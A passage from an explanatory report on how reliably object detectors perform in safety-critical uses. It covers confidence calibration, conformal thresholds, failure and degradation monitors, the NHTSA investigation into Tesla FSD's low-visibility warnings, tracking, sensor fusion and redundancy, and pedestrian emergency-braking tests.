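| Below 0.5 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 and above | 60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11. Most of it comes from the upper bin, where the scores imply 54 correct boxes but only 45 are correct.

Now suppose the evaluator also counts 900 boxes with an average score of 0.02, of which 9 are correct. The ECE falls to 0.02, although the 60 boxes a car might act on are as overconfident as before. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the lowest score the evaluator counted.

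Calibration also depends on the images. Engineers can correct a consistent bias by fitting a curve that maps confidence scores to measured accuracy, but a curve fitted to daytime photographs may be wrong at night.

### Good calibration with most pedestrians missed

Mahin and colleagues calculated the ECE of their five detectors in each condition.

| ECE | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
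| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

ECE does not show whether scores are too high or too low. DETR's scores must be far too high, because its precision for cars at night was only 0.18, which leaves little room for them to be too low. The YOLO models look excellent by comparison, but Mahin and colleagues do not report the number of bins or the lowest score they counted. Some of the YOLO models' advantage may come from large numbers of boxes with scores near zero.

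A more basic problem is that ECE covers only the boxes a detector returns, so it ignores the objects the detector misses. All three YOLO models had a lower ECE at night than in clear weather, although their mAP50 fell by more than half. At night, YOLO11m had an ECE of 0.014 but found only 36 per cent of the people.

Well-calibrated confidence scores make the reported boxes easier to use, for example when a braking system has to balance the chance that a pedestrian is ahead against the risk of stopping suddenly. Warning that the detector has missed an object requires other methods.

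### Setting the error rate in advance

Conformal prediction uses labelled data to choose a confidence threshold that keeps the average error below a stated rate. It works with almost any detector, without retraining. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the threshold, the boxes and the class names together.

The engineer first collects n labelled calibration images that played no part in training, and chooses a loss, such as the share of an image's pedestrians that the detector misses. This loss runs from 0 to B = 1, and lowering the threshold reduces it. The engineer then lowers the threshold just far enough that

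(sum of the losses on the n images + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted error rate. The added B allows for the worst possible result on the next image.

With 999 calibration images and an α of 0.10, the losses may total at most 99. Suppose they total 240 at a threshold of 0.5, 150 at 0.3 and 99 at 0.12. The engineer sets the threshold to 0.12, which keeps the expected loss on a new image at or below 0.10. If the losses change smoothly with the threshold, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), or 0.098, so the threshold is hardly lower than it needs to be. The guarantee does not limit the number of false alarms, which may be large at 0.12.

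A similar calculation sets a margin around each box that remains. If a box sits 20 pixels too far to the right, adding a 20-pixel margin on every side makes it cover the whole pedestrian. The method can also replace a single class name with a short list, such as "boat or plane". The threshold comes first because it determines which boxes need margins and lists. Andéol and colleagues designed the procedure to need only one set of calibration images for the whole sequence.

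The guarantee holds only if the calibration images and the new image are independent draws from the same source. The training images may come from elsewhere, so a factory can calibrate an existing detector on its own pictures. Suppose a carmaker's calibration set is nine-tenths day images and one-tenth night images, and the detector misses 7 per cent of pedestrians by day and 37 per cent at night. The average is 10 per cent, which satisfies the guarantee, but a car that drives only at night will miss more than a third of pedestrians. Video also violates the condition, because successive frames are not independent.

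The theorem also assumes that the most permissive setting reduces the loss to zero. If some pedestrians get no box at any threshold, a loss based on missed pedestrians violates this assumption.

In its simplest form, conformal prediction adds the same margin to every box. This makes the output more cautious but does not identify the images on which the detector is failing.

### Predicting which images contain a missed person

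In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a second network to recognise images in which a detector had missed a person. They ran the large version of YOLOv8 on about 64,000 COCO photographs of people and labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector missed even one person.

For each photograph, the predictor receives YOLOv8's internal features and a summary from DINO, a general-purpose network and forerunner of DINOv3. It converts each of these into 64 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Training makes the two arrows point the same way for safe photographs and different ways for unsafe ones. In use, a wide angle between the arrows triggers a warning.

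The team set the cut-off to give a false-warning rate of 5 per cent on ordinary COCO photographs, then used the same cut-off on the unusual pictures of COCO-O. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found.

| Pictures | All pictures | Pictures without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO photographs | 64.3 | 84.5 |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1 | 71.4 |
| Handmade objects | 31.5 | 37.0 |
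| Paintings | 29.7 | 36.2 |
| Sketches | 24.9 | 29.5 |
| Cartoons | 13.2 | 19.3 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 11.9 |

When pictures that triggered a warning were set aside, the share of people the detector missed fell from 35.7 to 15.5 per cent on ordinary photographs, but only from 33.9 to 28.6 per cent in bad weather. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of about 85 per cent on unfamiliar kinds of picture too, but its own results average 34.2 per cent over the six COCO-O settings.

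The predictor raises recall by setting pictures aside, without finding any more people, and the main results do not include how many pictures it set aside. A filter that rejected every picture of a crowded street would also raise recall, but it would be of little use in a city.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested three established methods that flag images with unusual features. These raised recall on ordinary COCO photographs by about one point at most, presumably because the detector misses many people in pictures with no unusual features. On sketches, which are unusual, two of the three did better than the new predictor.

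Replacing the angle between the arrows with a small conventional network lowered recall on COCO only from 84.5 to 83.7 per cent, so the angle matters less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. A predictor that used DINO's summary without YOLOv8's features reached 69.1 per cent. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining the two descriptions and training on real failures.

Running DINO beside the detector takes considerable computing time, which the team did not measure. They suggest checking only some frames of a video. If the check ran three times a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel almost 5 metres between checks.

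Collecting labelled failures is expensive, and some methods do without them. In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) altered an image's colours or apparent weather several times without moving anything in it, and measured how much the detector's boxes overlapped between versions. They used this score to judge which of two detectors had done better on each image. The result matched the labels 95 per cent of the time, but only after they set aside nearly two-thirds of the images on which the labels clearly favoured one detector. A looser rule set aside a third of these images and gave 75 per cent agreement.

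Stable boxes are weak evidence that the detector has found everyone. The score is high even if the detector boxes a parked car in every version and misses the pedestrian beside it in every version. If it returns no boxes, the score is zero whether the street is empty or full of people.

### Judging the image itself

A degradation monitor measures how far an image departs from normal picture quality, without using the detector's predicted boxes. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built one by attaching a small network to a detector's internal features.

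To train it, they took two different clean photographs and damaged both with the same recipe, such as blur followed by compression. The network learned to give such a pair similar codes, and to give photographs with different damage different codes. Since the two photographs have only the damage in common, the code describes the damage and largely leaves out the scene. The average code of clean photographs serves as a reference, and the warning score is

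score = 1 − cosine similarity between the image's code and the reference.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two codes point in the same direction. An engineer sets the warning threshold using clean images, so this method needs no examples of missed objects.

The team tested the monitor on COCO pictures with artificial damage at five severities. They set each method's threshold so that 5 per cent of clean pictures triggered a false warning. The table shows the percentage of damaged pictures that triggered no warning.

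| Source of the warning | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation monitor on YOLOv10 | 26 | 21 | 9 |
| Network trained to judge picture quality (ARNIQA) | 56 | 44 | 37 |
| Test for unusual detector features | 89 | 75 | 40 |
| Confidence scores of RetinaNet's top three boxes | 90 | 79 | 53 |

Confidence scores gave almost no warning when images were mildly damaged, and they missed half of the most badly damaged ones. The degradation monitor did much better and added only 0.67 milliseconds to YOLOv10's running time of 4.87 milliseconds.

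Even so, a false-warning rate of 5 per cent is high for a car. Suppose one image in a hundred is severely degraded. Out of 10,000 images, the monitor would correctly flag about 91 of the 100 degraded ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about one warning in six would be genuine. A driver would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Requiring a warning to last for several frames would help less than expected, because false warnings, like misses, tend to repeat from frame to frame. Catching more of the mild damage raises the false-warning rate further. To flag 95 per cent of the images at severity 1, the monitor had to flag 57 per cent of the clean ones as well.

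Real bad weather was harder for the monitor to detect than artificial damage. Becker and colleagues measured the chance that the monitor would score a random bad-weather picture higher than a random clear one, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing. In a collection called Seeing Through Fog, the result was 69 per cent for heavy snow, 77 for dense fog and 79 for heavy rain. Adding artificial weather to the training raised these figures to 72, 82 and 87. For light snow in another collection, it raised the figure from 51 to 81 per cent. The team had removed doubtful cases, such as "rainy" pictures that showed only a wet road, so results on an ordinary mixture of weather would probably be worse.

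None of these tests covered night, the condition in which Mahin and colleagues' detectors lost the most accuracy. The monitor may work poorly at night, since it did no better than chance at the first four of five levels of artificial darkening.

The degradation monitor detects unusual images rather than failed detections. Across 120 combinations of damage type and severity, the damage that the monitor separated best from clean pictures also tended to lower YOLOv10's accuracy most (a rank correlation of 0.85). This correlation is across kinds of damage and does not predict the result on a single picture. If the detector missed a child in a sharp, well-lit photograph, the monitor would probably not warn of it. A failure predictor could cover some of those cases, and a degradation monitor could help in bad weather, where Zimmermann and colleagues' predictor gained little. Neither paper tests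 the two together.

### What happens after a warning

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes how an automated car could respond to a warning by excluding a detector that disagrees with the others, switching to simpler software that does not learn from examples, or stopping.

In a car park, the team drove a Volkswagen ID.3 towards a person lying on the road, a posture missing from the detector's training pictures. The monitor flagged the scene as unfamiliar and triggered an emergency stop. The team then retrained the detector on the recorded scene. On the second run it recognised the person, so the monitor raised no flag. The team gave no error rates for these demonstrations and had not yet tested the switch to the simpler software.

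Most cars on sale instead rely on the driver to take over, so the warning has to come early enough for a person to react. At 100 km/h, a warning one second before a collision leaves the driver 28 metres.

### Tesla's warnings of poor visibility

The largest public case about such warnings concerns Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a driver must supervise. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. As part of that change, according to the trade publication Just Auto, it introduced a "degradation detection" system that is supposed to alert the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras.

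In October 2024, the US regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation covering about 2.4 million cars, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The investigation began with four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3 cars, and one of those reports alleged an injury, according to the CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

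On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can pursue a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars across the Model S, X, 3, Y and Cybertruck. NHTSA's opening document describes the alleged defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". Just Auto counts nine possibly related incidents, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, plus six more under review. Later press accounts mention only one injury crash.

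Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's main findings. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. From Tesla's answers, the regulator learned of further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

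If the findings are right, this was a common-cause failure, in which the same glare or dust that hid the vehicle from the detector also kept the warning system from alerting the driver. Both depended on the same cameras. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reports that Tesla's engineers had advised against removing radar because weather and light can impair cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that the cameras became so good that radar made the combined signal worse.

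Tesla did change the warning system. According to Electrek, it began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes. The regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting.

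The nine crashes are evidence that FSD's warnings can fail when drivers need them. They don't give a failure rate, which would require knowing how often FSD was used in poor visibility, how often it alerted the driver in time, and how often it gave a false alert.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence about FSD's possible failure to alert drivers with enough time to respond (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). In the 24-part letter, NHTSA demands an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). A Chinese summary of Electrek's report, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), adds that the investigation also covers a 2024 change that turned the alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

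Tesla had until 12 August to reply. On 5 August it asked for more time on some of the questions, and NHTSA agreed the next day (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was still open then.

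## From single images to a whole system: tracking and several sensors

A car has more than one chance to detect a pedestrian. Its camera takes ten or more pictures a second, and many cars also carry radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The whole system can therefore miss very few pedestrians even if its detector often misses them in single images. The number it misses depends mostly on whether misses in different images and sensors are independent of one another.

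### Ten chances to see one pedestrian

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20 per cent of frames, and a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely. The chance that it misses the pedestrian in ten frames out of ten is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001, or about one in ten million.

Now add a 1 per cent chance of some condition that defeats every frame, such as low sun shining into the lens. The total becomes

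0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0000001 ≈ 0.01, or about one in a hundred.

This is an example of common-cause failure. The shared condition raises the risk about 100,000-fold, and neither a better detector nor more frames would lower it much. Halving the miss rate per frame cuts the first figure to one in ten billion but leaves the total at 1 per cent. The lens flare from emergency lights was such a condition.

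The car also keeps moving while the system waits for extra frames. At 10 frames a second, ten frames take one second, in which a car travels 14 metres at 50 km/h and 28 metres at 100 km/h. A camera running at 30 frames a second cuts those distances to a third, but its consecutive frames are more alike, so each adds less new evidence.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that frames taken within a metre of each other are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 metres. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. If it is roughly right, a vehicle must travel 90 metres to collect ten nearly independent frames, which is too far if a pedestrian was 80 metres away at the first frame. Fog can last for kilometres, so it can affect all ten frames even at that spacing.

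An argument that a car is safe must therefore connect errors in single frames to dangerous runs of errors. *The missing link* (2021) does this with a formula that can vary with conditions such as rain or darkness, which may alter how errors cluster. A dangerous run can also consist of position errors rather than misses. If the detector repeatedly misplaces the box around an oncoming car, the system may misjudge the car's speed and turn left in front of it.

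### Linking boxes into tracks

A tracker is software that links an object's boxes across successive frames. It predicts where each known object will appear next, usually from the object's recent speed, and matches these predictions to the new boxes by overlap or distance. It then uses each match to correct its estimate of the object's position and speed. A box that matches no prediction starts a new, tentative track.

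Most trackers do not report a new object at once, because it may be a false alarm. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) describes a tracker that confirms an object after at least half a second and five matches. It then keeps the object through gaps of up to half a second, but drops an unconfirmed one after 0.2 seconds without a match. *aUToTrack* (2019), written for a self-driving competition, uses a stricter trial period in which a single missed frame removes the object. It drops a confirmed object only after the detector has missed it in five frames in a row.

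Suppose such a trial requires hits in five consecutive frames, and the detector again misses 20 per cent of frames independently. The pedestrian then has a 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, chance of passing at the first attempt, and needs about ten frames on average. Accepting any five hits, with gaps allowed, reduces the average to about six. A strict trial can make a mediocre detector useless. If the detector found the pedestrian in only 36 per cent of frames, five hits in a row would take 257 frames on average, or almost 26 seconds at 10 frames a second.

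Requiring detections in several consecutive frames before confirming a track removes false alarms that flicker. A reflection that produces a box in 10 per cent of frames, at random, has a one in 100,000 chance of producing one in five consecutive frames. But a life-size picture of a person on a bus shelter could produce a box in every frame and be confirmed. Keeping tracks through gaps in detection also creates false alarms, because the tracker continues to report a person for a moment after they have stepped behind a wall.

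The driving dataset *nuScenes* (2019) includes two measures of these delays: the time before a tracker first picks up an object and the longest gap afterwards. It includes them because many short breaks may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds.

### How long a tracker can manage without the detector

In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) gave seven trackers the same detections of pedestrians, recorded by a mobile robot on a university campus. They then looked at the gaps in which the detector stopped detecting someone. A tracker succeeded if it kept reporting the same person in roughly the right place throughout the gap.

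After one second without detections, the best tracker, SimpleTrack, was still right in 45.4 per cent of cases. The team's own tracker was right in 37.0 per cent, and the other five in less than 1 per cent. When the team gave its tracker the pedestrians' true identities and movements, its score rose to 86.8 per cent, so most of its errors came from a lack of information about where people had gone.

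The very low scores are partly due to the trackers' settings. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados tuned the trackers for the best overall accuracy score, which penalises reporting wrong positions. Several trackers therefore stop reporting a lost person almost at once but keep a record of them. Fast-Poly kept reporting a valid position through only about 0.2 per cent of half-second gaps, yet gave the person the same identity afterwards in 78.9 per cent. That is good enough for counting visitors, but a robot planning its path needs the person's position during the gap.

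None of this was visible in the overall scores, which ranged only from 24.3 to 29.7 per cent. Several trackers also fell below 10 frames a second in crowds when run on the kind of small computer that robots carry. People on foot change direction more freely than cars do, so the trackers may perform better on motorway vehicles than these results suggest.

### Two sensors that each miss one object in a hundred

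The same reasoning applies to different sensors looking at the same moment. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 per cent of objects independently, both miss the same object once in 10,000. If a share s of each sensor's failures has a common cause, and p is the miss rate, then

chance that both miss = s × p + ((1 − s) × p)².

If each sensor fails with probability p = 0.01 and a tenth of those failures are shared, the probability that both fail at once is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one in 925. Almost all of that comes from the shared failures, so a third sensor with the same weakness would lower the probability only to about one in 1,000.

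Neural networks can share far more than a tenth of their errors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks of different designs on separate data to recognise handwritten characters and small photographs. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation of about 0.60, where 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Two sensors or networks, each wrong 1% of the time | Both wrong |
|---|---|
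| Independent errors | 1 in 10,000 |
| A tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 925 |
| Correlation of 0.60 | about 1 in 166 |
| All failures shared | 1 in 100 |

These were toy tasks, much simpler than detecting objects on a road. Using different "sensors" (two-dimensional views of a three-dimensional digit from several sides) reduced the correlation between errors more than changing the networks did, but didn't make the errors independent. Special training could bring the correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse.

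Independence would also reduce the amount of testing needed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system misses fewer than one object in 10,000, an engineer needs to test it on about 30,000 independent objects without a miss. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, two independent sensors would need only about 370 objects each. The engineer would still need additional data to establish that the sensors are independent.

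All these figures assume that the car reacts when either sensor reports something, so the two sensors' false alarms add up. If the car reacts only when both sensors agree, false alarms become rarer, but the miss rate rises to nearly 2 per cent, higher than with either sensor alone.

### What blinds each sensor

A camera depends on external light, while lidar emits laser pulses and radar emits radio waves, so they have different weaknesses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sets out these differences in a catalogue of sensor faults.

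| Sensor | What it does well | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Recognises what an object is | Darkness, glare, fog, raindrops or condensation on the lens |
| Lidar | Measures distance and shape, by day or night | Fog, rain and snow, mud or ice on its window, very dark surfaces, pulses from other lidars |
| Radar | Measures distance and speed, even in fog | Water or dirt on its cover, reflections that create ghost objects, interference |

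Some problems involve more than one sensor. Mud can cover a camera and a lidar at once, and a strong enough lidar pulse can permanently damage a camera's pixels. Vibration and heat can shift one sensor relative to another, so two working sensors place the same pedestrian in different positions. Possenti and colleagues also note that software that combines sensor data can hide a fault without identifying the sensor responsible.

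### Gains at night and in fog

Combining the sensors' data is called fusion. *SAMFusion* (2025) fuses data from an ordinary camera, lidar, radar and a gated camera, which sends out flashes of light and times its shutter to catch the reflections from chosen distances. The paper tests the method on recordings from northern Europe. These are the AP scores for detecting pedestrians at night and placing them correctly in three dimensions.

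| Sensors | 30–50 m away | 50–80 m away |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary camera | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| Lidar | 48.1 | 14.6 |
| Camera and lidar, best of four methods | 61.1 | 23.2 |
| All four sensors | 67.6 | 27.1 |

In fog, the four-sensor system scored 34.3 at 50 to 80 metres, twice the 17.1 of the best camera-and-lidar method. Within 30 metres, it led by only 4 points.

The camera's score understates how well it captures the scene, because a single camera has to infer distance from the image. A detector using two side-by-side cameras scored 21.6 at 30 to 50 metres. The single-camera detector is also an old design.

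Radar helped mainly by day, and the gated camera helped mainly at night. With the same network at 50 to 80 metres, adding radar to camera and lidar raised the score from 28.6 to 35.0 by day, but only from 20.8 to 21.0 at night. Adding the gated camera as well raised the night score to 26.9 and hardly changed the day score.

### When an extra sensor makes detection worse

A fusion network learns from its training data how much to rely on each sensor, and that balance can be wrong in weather the data didn't include. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019) trained detectors only in clear weather and tested them in dense fog. For easily visible cars, the average precision (AP) of a lidar-only detector fell from 73.5 to 29.0. A camera-only detector rose from 85.4 to 87.9, probably because the foggy scenes were simpler. A conventional fusion of four sensors fell from 87.7 to 74.1, well below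 the camera alone.

The paper's remedy measures how much information each patch of each sensor's data contains and gives less weight to patches with little. This version scored 87.7 in dense fog. On easy cars it only matched the camera, but on the hardest ones it scored about two points higher.

Cameras can also cause the problem. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) added a camera to two detectors that already used lidar and radar, then sorted the test recordings by how much snow, rain or fog obscured the camera's view. The scores are AP for cars in bird's-eye view.

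| Detector | Clear view | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with weighted camera | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF with weighted camera | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

3D-LRF scored 13 points lower when the camera was useless, even though the lidar and radar data were unchanged. In the weighted version, a small network estimates the reliability R of each part of the camera image, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the camera's features there by 0.2 + 0.8R. This weighting removed nearly all the loss and also improved the results when snow or rain hid only part of the view.

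The network needed labels for clear, mixed and fully obscured images to learn the weights. When Park and colleagues let it learn them from detection results alone, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4. The method does not yet judge the reliability of lidar or radar. It is also slow, at about four frames a second for L4DR, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 3.3 metres between results.

Losing a sensor completely may be easier to handle than receiving bad data from it. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector trained with sensors sometimes removed at random, which kept 85 per cent of its mAP without cameras and 67 per cent without lidar. *TriNetra* (2026) reports that a surveillance system with ordinary and thermal cameras reached an mAP50 of about 25 with the thermal camera switched off, but only 14.6 when it relied fully on a badly saturated thermal image.

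### Five detectors and a vote

A cheaper form of redundancy is to run several detectors on the same camera image. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested this "N-version" approach on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. They started with YOLOv8n and added RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD one at a time.

They counted real objects and false boxes together and calculated the share that all the detectors got wrong. The third column below shows the share expected if each detector had YOLOv8n's error rate and the errors were independent. The last three columns give mAP at an IoU of 0.5 when the system keeps boxes returned by at least one detector, by at least half of them, or by all of them.

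| Detectors | All wrong (%) | If independent (%) | Any | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 3.8 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.7 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 0.03 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

Five detectors shared roughly 160 times as many errors as they would if their errors were independent. The true overlap may be greater, because the measure counts a false box from one detector as an error that the others corrected. Adding a detector that produces many false boxes can therefore make shared errors look rarer, even if all five miss the same pedestrians.

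Voting raised the score only slightly, from 0.588 for RetinaNet alone to 0.609 for the best combination, which used four detectors. Nagao and Machida also tried every pair and trio from a pool of seven detectors, and the best of those 56 combinations reached 0.593. At least one detector was often right, but there is no way to determine from the votes which one.

Detectors with similar designs tended to fail on the same items. Two YOLO models, v5n and v8n, were both wrong on 15.6 per cent of items, compared with 7.1 per cent for FCOS and SSD. But detectors with different designs can also fail together. SSD and YOLOv5n had the highest overlap, at 15.8 per cent. These results come from one simulated town and may not apply to real streets.

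### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar?

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. Waymo's sixth-generation driverless taxi system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*.

One argument for relying on cameras is that people drive with their eyes. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts this in TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, and calls cameras a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching a human driver. Cameras also keep costs down. In 2025 Elon Musk argued that lidar, like radar, can make a car less safe by introducing conflicting data.

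Fusion research gives some support to the argument for using only one kind of sensor, since a bad sensor can lower the accuracy of the whole system. But in Park and colleagues' tests the bad sensor was the camera, and weighting its input by reliability removed almost all of the loss in accuracy. Conflict between sensors therefore looks more like an engineering problem than a reason to use only one kind.

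Dolgov's main argument is that a car with weak sensors stops getting safer too early, however good its software becomes. Dolgov gave the example of a Waymo car that used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot after a branch caught in the wipers blocked its camera. A second camera pointing the same way can compensate for one blocked by a branch, but not for darkness or glare.

Darkness limits Tesla's robotaxi service. In October 2026 the company extended its Austin hours from 10 pm to 11 pm, and Musk said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, argues that lidar supplies its own light and does not need contrast. The *SAMFusion* results support this for pedestrians. At 30 to 50 metres, the lidar detector's AP fell from 51.8 by day to 48.1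 at night, and the single-camera detector's fell from 14.5 to 6.4.

A kitten returns far fewer laser pulses than a person, and DonanımHaber notes that a Waymo car has also run over a cat. Lidar should make such accidents rarer but not impossible. For a driverless car that must work at night and in fog, the evidence favours several kinds of sensor, provided the software can detect when one is unreliable. An operator that uses only cameras can still reduce the risk by narrowing the operating domain, as Tesla does when it stops taking passengers at 11 pm.

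## Where detectors are used in safety-critical work, and with what results

Whether a detector is worth using depends largely on what would happen without it. Suppose drivers fail to brake in time for 100 pedestrians. A backup system whose detector misses 40 per cent of people could still prevent 60 of those collisions, provided the system brakes early enough and its misses are unrelated to the drivers' own. If it tends to miss the same people as the drivers, it may prevent hardly any.

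Recall and AP therefore cannot replace measured outcomes, such as fewer crashes or fewer cancers found late. The best publicly documented uses differ widely in what the detector may do on its own and in how much harm its errors cause.

| Use | What the system does without asking anyone | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Brakes just before a collision | The driver gets no help | A sudden stop, perhaps a collision from behind | Cars without the system |
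| Driverless taxis | All the driving within the operating domain | Possibly a death | A needless stop in traffic | Human drivers in the same cities |
| Breast screening | Decides whether one or two radiologists read the images | A cancer may go on growing | Further tests for a healthy woman | Two radiologists without AI |
| Colonoscopy | Marks a spot on a screen | The doctor may still notice the growth | A second look | Doctors without AI |
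| Gun detection in schools | Sends an image to human reviewers | No early warning | A lockdown or armed police | Nothing, in most published accounts |

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, compared the crash records of cars with and without a version that detects pedestrians. Cars with the system had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 30 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022).

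The benefit depended on light and speed. Streetsblog USA (2022) gives the reduction as 32 per cent in daylight and 33 per cent on lit roads after dark. There was no difference between the two groups of cars on unlit roads at night or on roads with speed limits above 50 mph. Unlit roads at night accounted for 34 per cent of US pedestrian deaths between 2015 and 2019, so a 27 per cent cut in crashes probably means a smaller cut in deaths. The study, *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, concludes that the systems must work in the dark and at high speed to reduce deaths meaningfully.

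Darkness can cause a common-cause failure because it hides pedestrians from both the driver and the camera, so the camera is weakest as a backup when drivers most need one.

Newer cars seem to be better at avoiding pedestrians at night. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, drove test cars at 25 mph towards a robotic adult pedestrian crossing a closed course (Carrier Management, 2025). AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that the cars avoided the pedestrian in none of the 2019 night tests and 60 per cent of the 2025 night tests, though results varied by model. High-visibility clothing did not worsen avoidance by day, but at night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

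IIHS had found a similar problem with reflective clothing. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The table shows the average percentage reduction in speed on low beams, from the figures in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). US federal guidance recommends 20 lux of lighting at a crossing.

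| Car and added lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30 | 53 | 0 | 38 |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31 | 58 | 0 | 33 |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84 | 62 | 0 | 32 |
| Subaru Forester, none | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
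| Subaru Forester, 10 lux | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Road workers wear strips in this pattern because human drivers quickly recognise the moving strips as a person. For a dummy in white clothes, the Honda slowed less at 20 lux than at 10, and the Mazda slowed slightly less with each increase in light.

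The Honda had earned the second-highest grade in IIHS's earlier night-time rating, which used dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, but in the new tests it hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs. Good performance with one outfit evidently did not predict good performance with others. The Subaru stopped in every run but one, so a production car could do the task in 2023.

These tests evaluate whole systems, so they do not show which part failed. The Honda's detector may have returned no box or one with too low a score, or the braking software may have rejected a good box. IIHS says the cause is unclear.

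### Driverless taxis

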